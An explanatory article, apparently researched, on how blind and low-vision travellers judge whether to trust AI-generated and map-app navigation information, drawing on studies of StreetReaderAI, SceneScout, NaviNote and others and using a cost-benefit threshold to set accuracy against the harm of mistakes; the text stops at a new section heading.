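# How blind and low-vision people decide whether to trust AI navigation information, and why they check it against other apps

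## What do blind travellers use to find their way, and what does it mean to trust it well?

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or sight so limited that glasses cannot correct it. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi et al., 2026) cites World Health Organization figures of about 43 million blind people and another 295 million with moderate to severe impairment. For most of history, the white cane and the guide dog were the only travel aids in wide use. Smartphones added spoken maps, and more recent AI models can answer questions in ordinary language about a photograph or live camera view. These models sometimes describe things that are not there, which a sighted user would usually notice. A blind user often has no way to see the error, and must decide on other grounds whether to act on the answer or check it against a second source first.

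Suppose a blind woman is walking from a bus stop to a café she has never visited. At each step she depends on her cane to feel the kerb, a change of paving or a bin in her way as the tip touches it. A guide dog would steer her around the bin and stop at the crossing. Zandi and colleagues, who surveyed 108 studies of navigation aids, note that neither a cane nor a dog can read a sign, pick out an entrance, name a landmark or find a new route around a building site. The cane also samples only the ground, so it misses a low-hanging sign at head height. But both aids leave her free to listen, which she needs to do because the sound of traffic alongside helps her keep parallel to the road.

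She will have learned much of this in orientation and mobility training, which teaches people to travel safely using a cane or guide dog, hearing, touch and memory. Instructors teach students to judge how long they take to cross streets of different widths, so that they can recognise a crossing where they cannot tell whether a gap in the traffic is long enough. Rehearsing a route before leaving home is also a standard part of the training (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025, *StreetReaderAI*).

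The route comes from a map app such as Google Maps or Apple Maps, which she operates through a screen reader, software that speaks or brailles what is on the screen. The app works out the turns from a stored network of streets and her satellite position. It cannot detect the bin, and it tells her little about the streets between the turns unless she stops and taps for it. Apps made for blind people provide more of this information. *The Benefits of Using a GPS Mobile Navigation App*, an older guide from the American Foundation for the Blind, describes how such apps read out each cross street, the occasional address and the shops as the walker approaches them. BlindSquare takes its places from two databases, Foursquare and OpenStreetMap, and leaves turn-by-turn directions to other apps. BlindSquare's *User Guide* says the app "will never substitute good orientation and traveling skills" and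 that users should judge for themselves whether its information is correct. VoiceVista, which does a similar job, is the successor to Soundscape, a discontinued app that Microsoft designed to run in the background while the walker uses a cane or dog.

So she may well have two apps running before she reaches the café, one for the turns and one for what she is passing. Blind and low-vision people who navigate by smartphone carry three or four navigation apps and switch among them, according to earlier research cited in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026). Froehlich and colleagues recruited eleven blind people, all of whom used white canes and two of whom also had guide dogs. Ten used Google or Apple Maps, seven used at least one blind-specific app, and eight reported using AI tools.

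A map app typically brings a blind traveller to the right building, but the entrance may be several metres further along. Aira, a company whose professional interpreters look through the caller's phone camera, calls this stretch "the last 50 feet". Its interpreters can describe the layout, the angle to walk and where the door handle is. Be My Eyes connects the traveller to a sighted volunteer, and the same app includes Be My AI, which describes photographs with no human involved. Seeing AI is another app that gives visual descriptions. When Be My AI wasn't enough, participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of how people use it, relied on spatial memory, hearing and mobility skills, or asked a person.

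Users can ask a conversational assistant about things no database records, such as whether the café looks busy or which side of the door has the step. In October 2026 Google began releasing Guided Vision, a feature of its Gemini Live assistant for blind and low-vision users. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reported that it describes the camera view in real time, takes follow-up questions and tells users to pan right or step back, for example, when the picture is poor. These instructions should help users aim a camera when they cannot see its view. It is less clear whether the feature helps them keep their bearings. A blind co-designer working with Liu and colleagues had used an earlier version of Gemini Live while walking across a campus they knew well and "got totally disoriented". They said it could give them the line from one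 point to the next but hardly ever the area. This was one person's experience, and they were also losing their hearing.

Some developers are trying to merge these jobs. Mobilio, a new app, uses beeps to guide a walker both along a route and around obstacles. Nature Asia (2026) reported that 14 blind or visually impaired people walked an outdoor path 13% faster on average with Mobilio and a cane than with Google Maps and a cane. In a separate comparison on an obstacle course, where they also used a cane, they bumped into fewer things with Mobilio but took about 17% longer.

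### Looking up and inferring

These aids get their answers in two ways, and most of what follows about trust depends on the difference.

A map app retrieves information that somebody has recorded, such as a street survey or a café's name and address, and matches it to the phone's position. The answer is wrong if the record is wrong or out of date, or if the satellite fix puts the walker on the wrong side of the road. These faults are fairly regular, in that a misplaced café stays misplaced for everyone who looks it up until somebody corrects the entry.

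A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text or speech, has no record of whether a café has a step, so it infers the answer. It converts the picture and the question into numbers and generates words that fit them, according to patterns it learned in training. Without a picture or a search result, it has only those patterns to go on. It can therefore be wrong about something in plain view, and it can answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Froehlich and colleagues saw this with StreetReaderAI, their prototype for exploring Google's stored panoramic street photographs by voice. When asked about a bike rack outside a Mexican restaurant, the AI said in some sessions that there wasn't one and correctly reported it in others, though the street was the same. A fluent but false statement like this is called a hallucination.

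The AI can also describe a picture accurately when the picture is out of date. One participant, visiting his own home in StreetReaderAI, heard a garage described and concluded that the photograph was taken when he still had one.

The AI chat told one participant that there was no Mexican restaurant nearby. But as he turned his virtual view, the prototype read one out from its list of nearby places, which came straight from the map database. He concluded, correctly, that the AI had "got confused". Froehlich and colleagues describe the geographic data as highly accurate and the AI descriptions as less dependable. They work at Google and the data came from Google Maps, so their assessment warrants some caution, but this case supports it.

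A camera view is sometimes more reliable than a map database. In *Stop looking at the map… Start looking through the camera*, Corona describes walking back to a hotel in Austin after midnight with a guide dog, a roommate and an Aira interpreter on the line. The interpreter kept relying on a map that did not match the streets, and the group circled and backtracked for nearly ten minutes. Corona then asked the interpreter to name anything visible through the camera, such as a business or a street sign. Once they had confirmed one landmark, they reached the hotel in under three minutes. The interpreter who read the camera view was a person, however, not an AI model.

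A traveller may not be able to tell whether an answer was looked up in map data or inferred by the model. StreetReaderAI gives map data to the same model that interprets the photographs, and uses one voice for both. Even with map data, a model still infers its answers rather than looking them up. Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the map geometry and the user's position on the map, and its spoken answers matched the reference only 83% of the time.

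### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms used here come from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trusting an answer about a route therefore means believing it will be right. Relying on the answer means acting on it, whatever one believes about it. People often rely on answers they trust, but time, effort and circumstances also affect what they do. The woman outside the café may doubt what her phone has told her and follow it anyway because it is raining and nobody else is around.

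Over-reliance means acting on answers that one should have doubted or checked. Lee and See call it misuse and trace it partly to overtrust, which is trust beyond what the system can deliver. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and it ran aground because the crew did not step in. Under-reliance, which they call disuse, means leaving good help unused, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. A traveller under-relies if she stays at home because she does not trust a sound route.

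Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when a person trusts a system that is usually right about as much as one that is often wrong. Trust is specific, and better for it, when it varies with the function or the conditions, such as daylight or night. Saying that someone "trusts Gemini" is therefore too vague, because she might reasonably believe it about the name over a shop and doubt it about how many metres away the shop is. Blind users in *Say It My Way* (2026) made a similar distinction and were warier of AI for navigation and distances than for other tasks, especially when short of time.

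Calibrating trust requires feedback, which sighted people get more easily than blind people. A sighted person who hears that the café door is on the left looks left, and over weeks of doing this she learns fairly well when the assistant is right. People with low vision can do some of this checking. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects in the camera view, all the low-vision participants noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlighting with what they could see. A blind user has to check in other ways, such as touching the door, asking someone or opening another app. Otherwise she doesn't find out about mistakes she never runs into, or about many of the times the assistant was right. One of Froehlich and colleagues' participants judged StreetReaderAI "pretty accurate" and then added, "I don't have vision so I don't really know".

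### When an answer is good enough to act on

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not settle what to do, because an answer that is right four times in five may be good enough for one purpose and reckless for another. Let B be what the traveller gains by acting on a right answer, L what she loses by acting on a wrong one, and p the chance that the answer is right. Measured against what she would have done without the answer, acting on it gains her pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

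p > L / (L + B).

Medicine has the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) credit the rule to Pauker and Kassirer's work from almost fifty years earlier, and write the threshold as 1/(r + 1), where r is the harm of wrongly holding back divided by the harm of wrongly going ahead. Here r is B/L, so the two formulas are the same.

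At the café door, a right answer from the assistant saves the woman five minutes of feeling her way along the shopfronts, and a wrong one loses her five minutes at the locked door of the shop next door. The threshold for following it is 5/(5 + 5), or 50%. Later she asks which of two stops her bus home leaves from. A right answer again saves five minutes, but a wrong one means missing the bus and losing 45, so the threshold is 45/(45 + 5), or 90%. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, following it saves her three minutes on average at the door but loses her five at the bus stop. She should therefore act on the first answer but not the second, even though she trusts the assistant equally both times.

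The formula also shows how much it matters that she can't check the door by sight. If she could see that she was at the wrong one, L might fall from five minutes to ten seconds and the threshold from 50% to about 3%, so almost any hint would be worth following. Froehlich and colleagues say that a blind user dropped at the wrong spot in their virtual streets has to discover the error and then work out which way to face, and that this is far harder than it is for a sighted user.

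Travellers don't do division on the pavement, and gains and losses rarely come in minutes. Nixon and colleagues therefore reverse the rule, starting with the probability that an answer is right and asking how much the harm from a mistake would have to outweigh the benefit of a right answer before it made sense not to act. A traveller who thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being right should act on it unless the harm from a mistake would be more than nine times the benefit of a right answer. She can judge that by feel, and people seem to do something like it already. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) adjusted their trust in AI according to how serious an error would be, and one of them would always double-check an answer about medicine. Estimating the probability is harder, and a person who seldom finds out when she was misled will tend to put it too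 high.

At a street crossing, an assistant must almost never be wrong to be worth trusting. If a correct answer that it is safe to cross saves the traveller one minute, and a wrong one leads to an accident that takes a month of her life, or 43,200 minutes (an absurdly low estimate), then about 99.998% of these answers must be right for relying on them to be worthwhile. That allows one wrong answer in some 43,000. To be 95% sure that an assistant met this threshold, a tester would need roughly 130,000 correct answers with no errors. Froehlich and colleagues scored 816 answers and Liu and colleagues scored 393, and both found errors.

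The companies also limit help with street crossings, even when a person is giving it. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the app to cross a street, whether a volunteer or Be My AI is describing the scene. Aira's interpreters will describe an intersection beforehand, including the number of lanes and whether the crossing runs at a slant, but will not predict when it is safe to go. Once the caller steps into the road, they stay silent unless she has asked for help with veering or obstacles. Guide Dogs NSW's mobility specialists, who are available through Be My Eyes, do not talk to users during a road crossing and recommend that they keep using their cane or dog throughout the call.

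## How often is the information wrong, and in what ways?

To use a threshold such as 50% or 90%, a traveller needs some idea of how often the answers she gets are right. In several studies, blind people used an AI system to learn about streets or a public square, and researchers then checked what it told them. Between 72% and 86% of the information was right, depending on the system and how the researchers marked it. Newer models have since replaced all the ones studied, so today's percentages are probably better. The kinds of mistake may last longer, and some come from the maps and photographs, so a better model would not fix them.

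### Questions about a street

StreetReaderAI, by Froehlich and colleagues, uses street-level images that camera cars take about every ten metres along a road. The user turns 45 degrees at a time with the arrow keys, or steps forward to the next panorama, and can ask a question aloud at any point. After each turn or step, the program sends Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model a picture of the view ahead, along with the address, the compass heading and a list of nearby places from Google Maps. The picture has about 0.4 megapixels, compared with 140 for the full panorama. The model keeps the earlier pictures from the session, so it can answer a question about a bus stop the user has turned away from, but it has no picture of anything she has not yet faced.

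The eleven participants virtually visited a café, a bus stop, a playground and a Mexican restaurant, and ten of them then looked for an ice cream shop in Minneapolis. About a quarter of what they said to the AI was about where something was, and another quarter was about whether something was there. The lead researcher noted errors during the sessions, and the team checked these notes against logs and video.

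Of the 816 scored questions, the model answered 703 correctly (86%), 32 wrongly (3.9%) and 26 partly correctly (3.2%), and it declined to answer 54 (6.6%). These add up to 815, so one question is missing from the breakdown. Forty of the 54 refusals concerned information the model had no access to, such as bus timetables, menus or places more than 50 metres away. A refusal does little harm, because the traveller knows she has to ask elsewhere. When the model did answer, about one answer in 13 was wrong or only partly correct.

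The mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Froehlich and colleagues asked every participant the same 20 questions about the bus stop, the playground and the restaurant, and let them use the AI to find the answers. Participants scored 93% on average, and all their mistakes came from the AI. On 15 of the 20 questions, everyone was right. Accuracy was only 64% for the restaurant's bike rack, which did not stand out in the picture, and 82% for the playground benches, which were some way off. An overall figure of 86% or 93% was therefore little help in judging any one answer, since a user could be nearly certain about a large bus shelter but not about a small rack.

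Twenty of the 32 wrong answers denied something that was there. Another four came when a participant asked about something, such as outdoor seating, before the restaurant was fully in view. In four more, the model mistook one thing for another, such as a yellow speed bump for a pedestrian crossing. In a Paris task, it also placed the Japanese restaurant on a street corner when the restaurant was in the middle of the block.

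It makes sense that the model was less reliable when it answered "no." It only has to find one bench to say correctly that there is one, but to rule benches out it must not miss any, including those outside the picture or too small to make out. Some of its "no" answers meant only that it could not detect a bench from that viewpoint.

The published error counts don't include the total number of "no" answers, so how much less reliable a "no" was than a "yes" can only be roughly estimated. Participants asked 243 questions about whether something was there. This estimate rounds that to 240 and assumes that the thing was there in half of them. If the model missed 20 of the 120 things that were there and wrongly reported four of the 120 that were absent, then 15% of its 136 "no" answers were wrong, compared with 4% of its 104 "yes" answers. People probably ask more often about things they expect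 to find, which makes the gap wider. If three quarters of the things were there and the number of errors stayed the same, 26% of the "no" answers were wrong, compared with only about 2% of the "yes" answers.

A user of StreetReaderAI therefore had good reason to trust a "yes" more than a "no". This matters most when she hopes for a "no", as when she asks whether there are steps, because she may fall if the answer is wrong. A wrong "no" about benches would only leave her standing for a while. A "yes" could also be wrong. The model sometimes reported outdoor seating at the Mexican restaurant, which had none.

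### Descriptions of a route

When a model writes a description instead of answering a question, it seems more likely to add things than to miss them. *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) tested a prototype that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe street-level imagery from Apple Maps. In one mode, the user enters a start and a destination and gets short, medium and long descriptions of every 30 to 40 metres of the walk. The model uses a 360-degree view at junctions and the 180 degrees ahead elsewhere. In the other mode, the user states a purpose, such as finding a quiet area to live in, and chooses a direction at each junction.

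Ten screen-reader users, all employees of a large US technology company, tried both modes, each in a place they knew and a place they didn't. Two of the three authors work at Apple, and the third did the research as an intern there. The researchers drew 126 descriptions at random from the session logs, containing more than 550 sentences, and compared each sentence with the pictures and map data the model had received. Two of them marked a small batch together and settled their differences, and one marked the rest.

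Of the model's sentences, 72% were judged correct, 14% partly correct and 8% wrong, while the remaining 6% could not be judged from the pictures. Among the errors, 40% were plausible details that were absent, such as pedestrian signals at a crossing that had none. Another 19% were factual errors such as misread text, 16% were spatial errors such as "left" for "right", and 16% were whole objects that did not exist, including a sign reading "Maintenance Yard". The remaining 9% have no label. One misread sign put Figueroa Avenue in the wrong part of town, and a participant caught the error only because they knew the streets.

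More than half of SceneScout's errors described something that wasn't there, while most of StreetReaderAI's missed something that was. Some of this difference comes from how the errors were counted. A researcher who checks a description sentence by sentence will catch a signal that isn't there, but won't count a bench that the description leaves out. The task also matters, because a model that chooses what to mention can fill in what that kind of place usually has, such as signals at a city crossing. A detail that sounds right for the place is therefore not more trustworthy for that reason, since invented details often sound right too.

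Listeners also hear several sentences at a time, so a description is more likely to contain an error than a single sentence is. The long descriptions averaged about eight sentences. If 8% of sentences are wrong and the errors are independent, a long description has a 51% chance (0.92^8) of containing no wrong sentence. For a medium description, which averaged three and a half sentences, the chance is about 75%. Errors probably cluster in difficult scenes, which would leave more descriptions free of wrong sentences than this estimate suggests, but the estimate also ignores the 14% of sentences that were only partly correct. Choosing short descriptions doesn't avoid the problem, because in the route mode they packed more facts into each sentence and had more errors per sentence.

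The later version of *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2026) reports the same 72% and 8%, according to an online summary. However, the summary describes the errors as evenly split among hallucinations, factual errors, spatial errors and plausible additions, which does not match the earlier breakdown. The overall accuracy figure is therefore better supported than the 40%.

### Answers drawn from records

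*NaviNote* (Chen, Aleotti and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether better records could stop a model from inventing things. The researchers worked in Golden Square in London, which is about 40 metres across. They scanned the square in advance, entered the position and size of its benches, bins and flower beds by hand, and added 39 notes on features such as low branches and steps. When a user asked a question, GPT-4o passed it to smaller models that searched these records, a public map, the internet or the phone's camera view. Most of the researchers work at Niantic Spatial, which makes the positioning technology that NaviNote uses.

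Eighteen blind and low-vision people asked 605 questions while exploring the square. NaviNote answered 83% correctly, 5.6% wrongly and 2.2% partly correctly. The speech recogniser misheard another 6.5%, and 3.0% got no answer. Only one of the 34 wrong answers was a hallucination. Half occurred because the models failed to fetch information the system already had. For example, when a participant asked about the statue's history, GPT-4o requested notes about history but left out the statue.

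Hand-made records almost eliminated invented details, but the overall share of wrong answers was no lower than StreetReaderAI's. The records covered only one small square, and someone would have to make new ones for every other place. The figures for the three systems are shown below, but they don't make a fair ranking because a sentence in a description can contain several facts, one of which is wrong, whereas a question usually asks for only one fact.

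| System | Model | Items marked | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetReaderAI | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 816 questions | 86% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 6.6% declined |
| SceneScout | GPT-4o | over 550 sentences | 72% | 14% | 8% | 6% undecidable |
| NaviNote | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 605 questions | 83% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.5% misheard, 3.0% unanswered |

### Errors in map apps

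A wrong satellite fix and a wrong map record feel the same to a pedestrian. The best measurement for blind pedestrians comes from a study in and around Boston, in which 24 legally blind people looked for bus stops using either Google Maps alone or All_Aboard, an app that uses the phone's camera. (Legally blind people have sight below a set limit, and some can see a little.) The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) describes All_Aboard as a neural network trained to recognize bus stop signs, which guides the user with sounds that vary with the distance to the sign.

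*All_Aboard app effectively aids blind and visually impaired commuters* (Mass Eye and Ear, 2024) reports that Google Maps got participants close enough to the bus stop only 52% of the time, with an average gap of 6.62 metres. With All_Aboard, the average gap was 1.54 metres and the success rate was 93%, although *Technology helps commuters with sight loss identify bus stops* (Association of Optometrists, 2024) gives the rate as 91%. The team that tested All_Aboard had also developed it, but the Google Maps result matters even without the comparison. A sighted person seven metres from a bus stop can see the sign and walk to it, but a blind person may wait in the wrong place and miss the bus. A 52% success rate is far below the 90% that made sense for someone who would lose 45 minutes by missing it.

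Google Maps also did surprisingly badly in suburban Newton, where tall buildings are less likely to block and reflect satellite signals. Gang Luo's research team suspects that the map itself is wrong, because they had previously found widespread errors in where Google Maps placed bus stops. If they are right, a phone would lead people to the wrong spot even with a perfect satellite fix.

Chen and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 10 metres for satellite positioning in general, and gaps of up to tens of metres near a destination when signals are poor or maps are incomplete. In Golden Square they instead used NaviNote, which matches the camera view against a stored three-dimensional scan and normally places the phone within a metre of its true position. The tracking still drifted during one participant's walk, and the participant stopped about two metres short of the destination.

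Small position errors can also make directions wrong or unclear. In Equal Entry's *Navigating with Two Mainstream Map Apps*, an undated test, Sofia Gallo walked a familiar route several times with Apple Maps and Google Maps in order to notice their mistakes. Apple Maps sometimes announced a turn in the middle of a block when the turn was at the next corner. Google Maps was a little more accurate about turns, but its first instruction was to head southwest on a pavement that ran east and west. Gallo also describes walking a few blocks the wrong way before the app updated its position. Neither app could make clear whether to cross the street before turning at a corner, because the two sides are only a few feet apart on the map. Both apps showed bus stops on the screen, but neither would give spoken directions to one. This was one person's test, and both apps may have changed since.

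Evidence on misplaced entrances and missing places is mostly anecdotal. One of Froehlich and colleagues' participants asked for his father's apartment building and landed at the back of it. Another chose a Chick-fil-A restaurant and got a different branch a few miles away on the same street. Both men knew the places and noticed the error immediately or soon after, but they might not have in an unfamiliar city. In *Self-reported use of technology by orientation and mobility clients*, a pre-pandemic survey in Australia and Malaysia, some respondents asked for more reliable satellite coverage and updated maps so that they could trust the information in unfamiliar places.

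None of these studies tested map apps and AI answers on the same questions, so the 52% doesn't show that an AI model is more accurate than a map. The map's 52% refers to getting within reach of a particular pole. An AI answer such as "the bus stop is ahead of you" could count as correct in StreetReaderAI without bringing anyone nearly that close. Jain and colleagues found map data generally more accurate and up to date than descriptions of street-level images, and Froehlich and colleagues say much the same. Both teams were thinking mainly of what is on a street and what it is called, and a map can be right about those things while placing them several metres off.

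### Old photographs

Jain and colleagues cite two studies of Google Street View, one of about 1,000 panoramas in 2013 and one of 74,000 in 2019. Both found that the images were two years old on average. The average may have gone up or down since then.

Whether two years matters depends on what the traveller wants to know. Kerbs and buildings change slowly, and in earlier studies, researchers who inspected pavements through street-level imagery mostly agreed with those who inspected them in person. Jain and colleagues judged that 79% of SceneScout's sentences described things likely to stay the same. Another 16% described things that might change, usually the season or how busy the street was, and 5% were probably already out of date because they described things like roadworks or a parked car. The paper reports that 95% of the descriptions were likely to stay true, but that figure is generous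 because it includes the 16% that might not.

This problem adds to the model's own errors, because the researchers checked each sentence against the picture, not against the street as it was that day. If the model is as accurate about lasting things as about temporary ones, then about 57% of all sentences (72% of 79%) were both fully correct about the picture and likely to still be true when somebody got there. Many of the others would also have been true, but a listener couldn't tell which.

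A capture date would help users judge whether an image is out of date. StreetReaderAI gives the date when the user presses a key, and the researchers taught every participant to use this feature. When asked afterwards, only a few participants had thought about the age of the images. Even with a date, users can't tell whether the scene has changed since the photograph was taken. One SceneScout participant heard about a construction zone and pointed out that the work could have finished since, and a blind user would have no way to know.

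### Where newer models stand

A newer model would probably have done better on most of these questions, but it is hard to say by how much, because the published tests of current models use different kinds of pictures and questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy. One task shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one would also solve the others.

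The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given four tries, they solved every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Problems of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

If a traveller asks one question and acts on the answer, the single-try score is the relevant one, and 97% would meet all but her strictest thresholds. The consistency score matters when she generalizes from experience. If an assistant correctly counts the doors along one street, she would like to conclude that it can count doors. That conclusion is riskier with a model that gets one picture right and a similar one wrong than it would be with a person. StreetReaderAI's users had the same problem with the bike rack.

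The 97% may also be too low for street scenes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which makes their test harder than a random sample of easy questions. Or it may be too high, because a blind person's photograph may be badly aimed or blurred. The test doesn't show how well the best models do on a distant bench.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected its questions more strictly. It contains 2,876 questions about pictures that three people all answered correctly, and it leaves out questions that AI models already handled well. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries. It answered only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and no model did better. The top score for reading text in images was 62.7%, by Qwen-3.8-Max. Because the easier questions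 were removed, these scores don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary shop sign. They do show that counting remains a particular weakness, which matters to anyone who asks how many doors along the café is.

A traveller may not be using one of the best models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including fast ones as well as the most capable. One of the 18 was consistently right on only 18.6% of the task families, though it solved nearly all of them when given four tries. Developers of navigation apps have a reason to choose fast models. StreetReaderAI's chat, which ran on one of Google's fast Flash models, replied in 0.8 seconds on average. NaviNote took 10.8 seconds to consult its several models and records, and six of its 18 users complained about the wait.

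## What makes a blind traveller believe or doubt an answer?

Few travellers know how often their app is wrong, and even if they did, they couldn't tell from an average whether the answer they had just heard was right. When deciding whether to trust an answer, they consider whether it fits what they know of the place, how well the app has done before, what kind of question it was and how serious a mistake would be. They also consider what they can touch or hear, and how clear the answer is. Some of these are much better guides to accuracy than others.

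Most of the evidence comes from two small studies. In one, by Jain and colleagues, ten people tried SceneScout and rated their trust in its descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 both for descriptions of a set route and for free exploration, though opinions about the routes varied more. All ten were technology-company employees, six of them software engineers, and they probably knew more about AI than most blind people do. "AI can hallucinate, let's be honest," one said. They took part by video call and never walked the routes, so their ratings don't show whether they would have followed the descriptions.

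In the other study, *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people (four totally blind and seven legally blind) used Be My AI. They did five set tasks in a laboratory, used the app in daily life for ten days while keeping a diary, and then discussed it in an interview. The study collected 418 exchanges with the app, 363 of them from the diaries. Participants generally trusted the app less when it gave the location or distance of things than when it described or identified them. They reported this in interviews and did not rate their trust, so the size of the difference is unknown.

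People may also praise an app more than they think it deserves. In the laboratory, one participant told Be My AI that its answer was "helpful" although she had not been able to find the door using its answers alone. The researchers suspect that participants wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. SceneScout's 3.5 may be a little high for the same reason.

### Fit with what the person already knows

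While working out which streets lay north of a junction they knew, one participant noticed that SceneScout had misplaced Figueroa Avenue and said, "there is no Figueroa Ave. over there." Jain and colleagues call the error a hallucinated name in one part of their paper and a misread sign in another. Another participant felt reassured after hearing that Central Avenue had apartment buildings with shops at street level, which was "exactly correct".

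A traveller has good reason to believe an answer that matches what she already knows, because her knowledge did not come from the model. If the model invents a street name, it is unlikely to match the one she remembers. General knowledge can also expose a mistake. When Be My AI gave a bag of salad an expiry date of February 2024, the woman holding it knew the salad couldn't be that old.

General knowledge is much less useful for catching errors that sound plausible, as many of SceneScout's did. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. On her own street, a traveller recognises 15 of the 20 wrong answers and accepts the other 85 answers, so 94% of what she accepts is right. On an unfamiliar street, she can only judge whether an answer sounds likely. She catches two wrong answers and accepts the other 98, of which 82% are right. These catch rates are invented, and the calculation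 assumes that she never rejects a right answer, but they show how the same assistant could meet the 90% threshold for choosing a bus stop in one place and miss it in another.

A blind traveller may reject some correct answers because her memory of a place is out of date. *Positive feedback* (Pivar, 2026), a study of navigation with five blind and low-vision people in Canada, notes that an unexpected change can make a familiar place unfamiliar. If a shop has moved since her last visit, a correct description will sound wrong to her.

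### A record of right answers

The participant who recognised Central Avenue gave SceneScout four out of five, but added that "my sample size isn't big enough". The sample she needs depends on the threshold. If an assistant is right with probability p, it gets n independent questions right in a row with probability pⁿ. An assistant that was right half the time would get five in a row only 3% of the time, so five right answers are fairly good evidence that it meets the 50% threshold for the café door. For the 90% threshold at the bus stop, she would need 29 right answers in a row to bring that chance below 5% (0.9²⁹), or 46 answers if one of them was wrong.

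An assistant that is right only 80% of the time would still give ten right answers in a row about once in nine attempts, so a run of ten might convince a traveller too easily. The questions also have to be of the same kind, and ten about one photograph are weaker evidence than ten about different streets.

Few people build up such a record quickly. Participants in *Say It My Way* logged between 22 and 48 exchanges each in ten days, but fewer than a tenth of the exchanges, about three per person, were about finding objects or getting oriented. Their caution about location therefore can't come from much experience during the diary, though most had used similar apps before.

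Some people decide much sooner. One woman who was new to this kind of app said she had no problem trusting AI, partly because of the results she was seeing. But a SceneScout participant who was told about audible pedestrian signals that weren't there said, "If the data is incorrect, I'm not going to trust it at all." That standard makes sense for pedestrian signals, but applying it to everything would soon rule out every system described here.

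Knowing when an app goes wrong is more useful than having a single overall judgement of its reliability. Five low-vision participants in *NavSight in the Wild* formed theories about when the app failed and changed how they used it. One found its highlighting accurate when she held the phone still, but saw it flicker as she walked. Two others believed it worked better when they asked it to recognise fewer types of object. Users could find no pattern in other errors. For example, the app marked some stair handrails as fences but not others. A blind user can form theories about an app's errors only from the mistakes she happens to discover.

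### The kind of question

Participants in *Say It My Way* were right to be warier about distance. Be My AI tended to avoid estimating measurements, for example when one man asked it to guess how deep some snow was. One woman did not trust the app for "moving from one area to another" and would not use it alone at night. Jain and colleagues also concluded that models could not yet reason about space as precisely as blind travellers need, though newer models may be more precise.

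Part of this caution comes from the risk of distraction, which would remain even if every answer were right. Another participant said that using the app on the street would take her attention away from her surroundings.

Participants were less wary when the app read printed text, but this trust was less justified. One assumed that the app would not invent what was on a package, and a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were hard for them to check. Others were more careful, including a lawyer who did not trust the app to read text. If the Figueroa Avenue error came from a misread sign, it suggests his caution was justified. The model may have guessed some of the letters in a street name, even when the name sounds copied from the picture.

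The distinction between "describing" and "locating" also doesn't separate safe questions from unsafe ones very well. One participant trusted Be My AI to say whether a pavement was clear. The researchers count this as identification, but to a walker it is a question about hazards. Saying that the pavement is clear is also a "no" answer (no obstacles), and most of StreetReaderAI's errors were wrong "no" answers. The short answers that people wanted in a hurry often had the same weakness. One man imagined a "hurry button" that would tell him only that his clothes had no stain, but missing a stain would probably matter less than missing a step.

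### What a mistake would cost

People tend to say they "trust" an answer both when they think it is likely to be right and when they have enough evidence to act on it. If a mistake could do more harm, they have reason to want better evidence, even when the answer is just as likely to be right. Participants in *Say It My Way* said they trusted the app with food and clothes but wanted a sighted person to check medicines, though they may have thought it read medicine labels just as accurately. Similarly, one woman preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path and a wrong answer could have hurt her.

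Before chatbots could describe a street, researchers had noticed that the consequences of an error matter. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examined how the context of use affects whether blind people accept a navigation aid's mistakes. An earlier poster, *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016), reports an online survey that asked 41 blind people how far they would accept three types of error from an indoor navigation aid. Their answers depended on the type of error and on the social and physical setting. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) similarly reports that, in earlier research, people could manage some navigation errors in familiar places, but errors that embarrassed them in front of bystanders were a problem.

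The survey asked people to predict their reactions, and they may be less forgiving than they expected after an actual mistake, such as walking into the wrong room during a meeting. Later studies of people using working systems suggest similar reactions. In *NavSight in the Wild*, users tolerated the app's highlighting errors unless they hid a hazard. In *Touvigation* (2026), which tested a system that guides blind people to objects in unfamiliar rooms, one participant described groping around in front of colleagues as "rather awkward and unpleasant".

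L in the earlier formula should include embarrassment as well as lost time and injury. If fumbling at the wrong café door in front of a full terrace feels as bad as losing another ten minutes, L rises from 5 to 15 and the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, even though the assistant is just as accurate as before.

Fear of embarrassment can also lead people to rely on an answer they doubt. They could check it by feeling for the door handle or asking a stranger, but either could feel awkward, so they may skip the check and act on the phone's answer. The interviews don't show how often this happens, but this fear won't always make people more careful.

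### Touch, hearing and the cane

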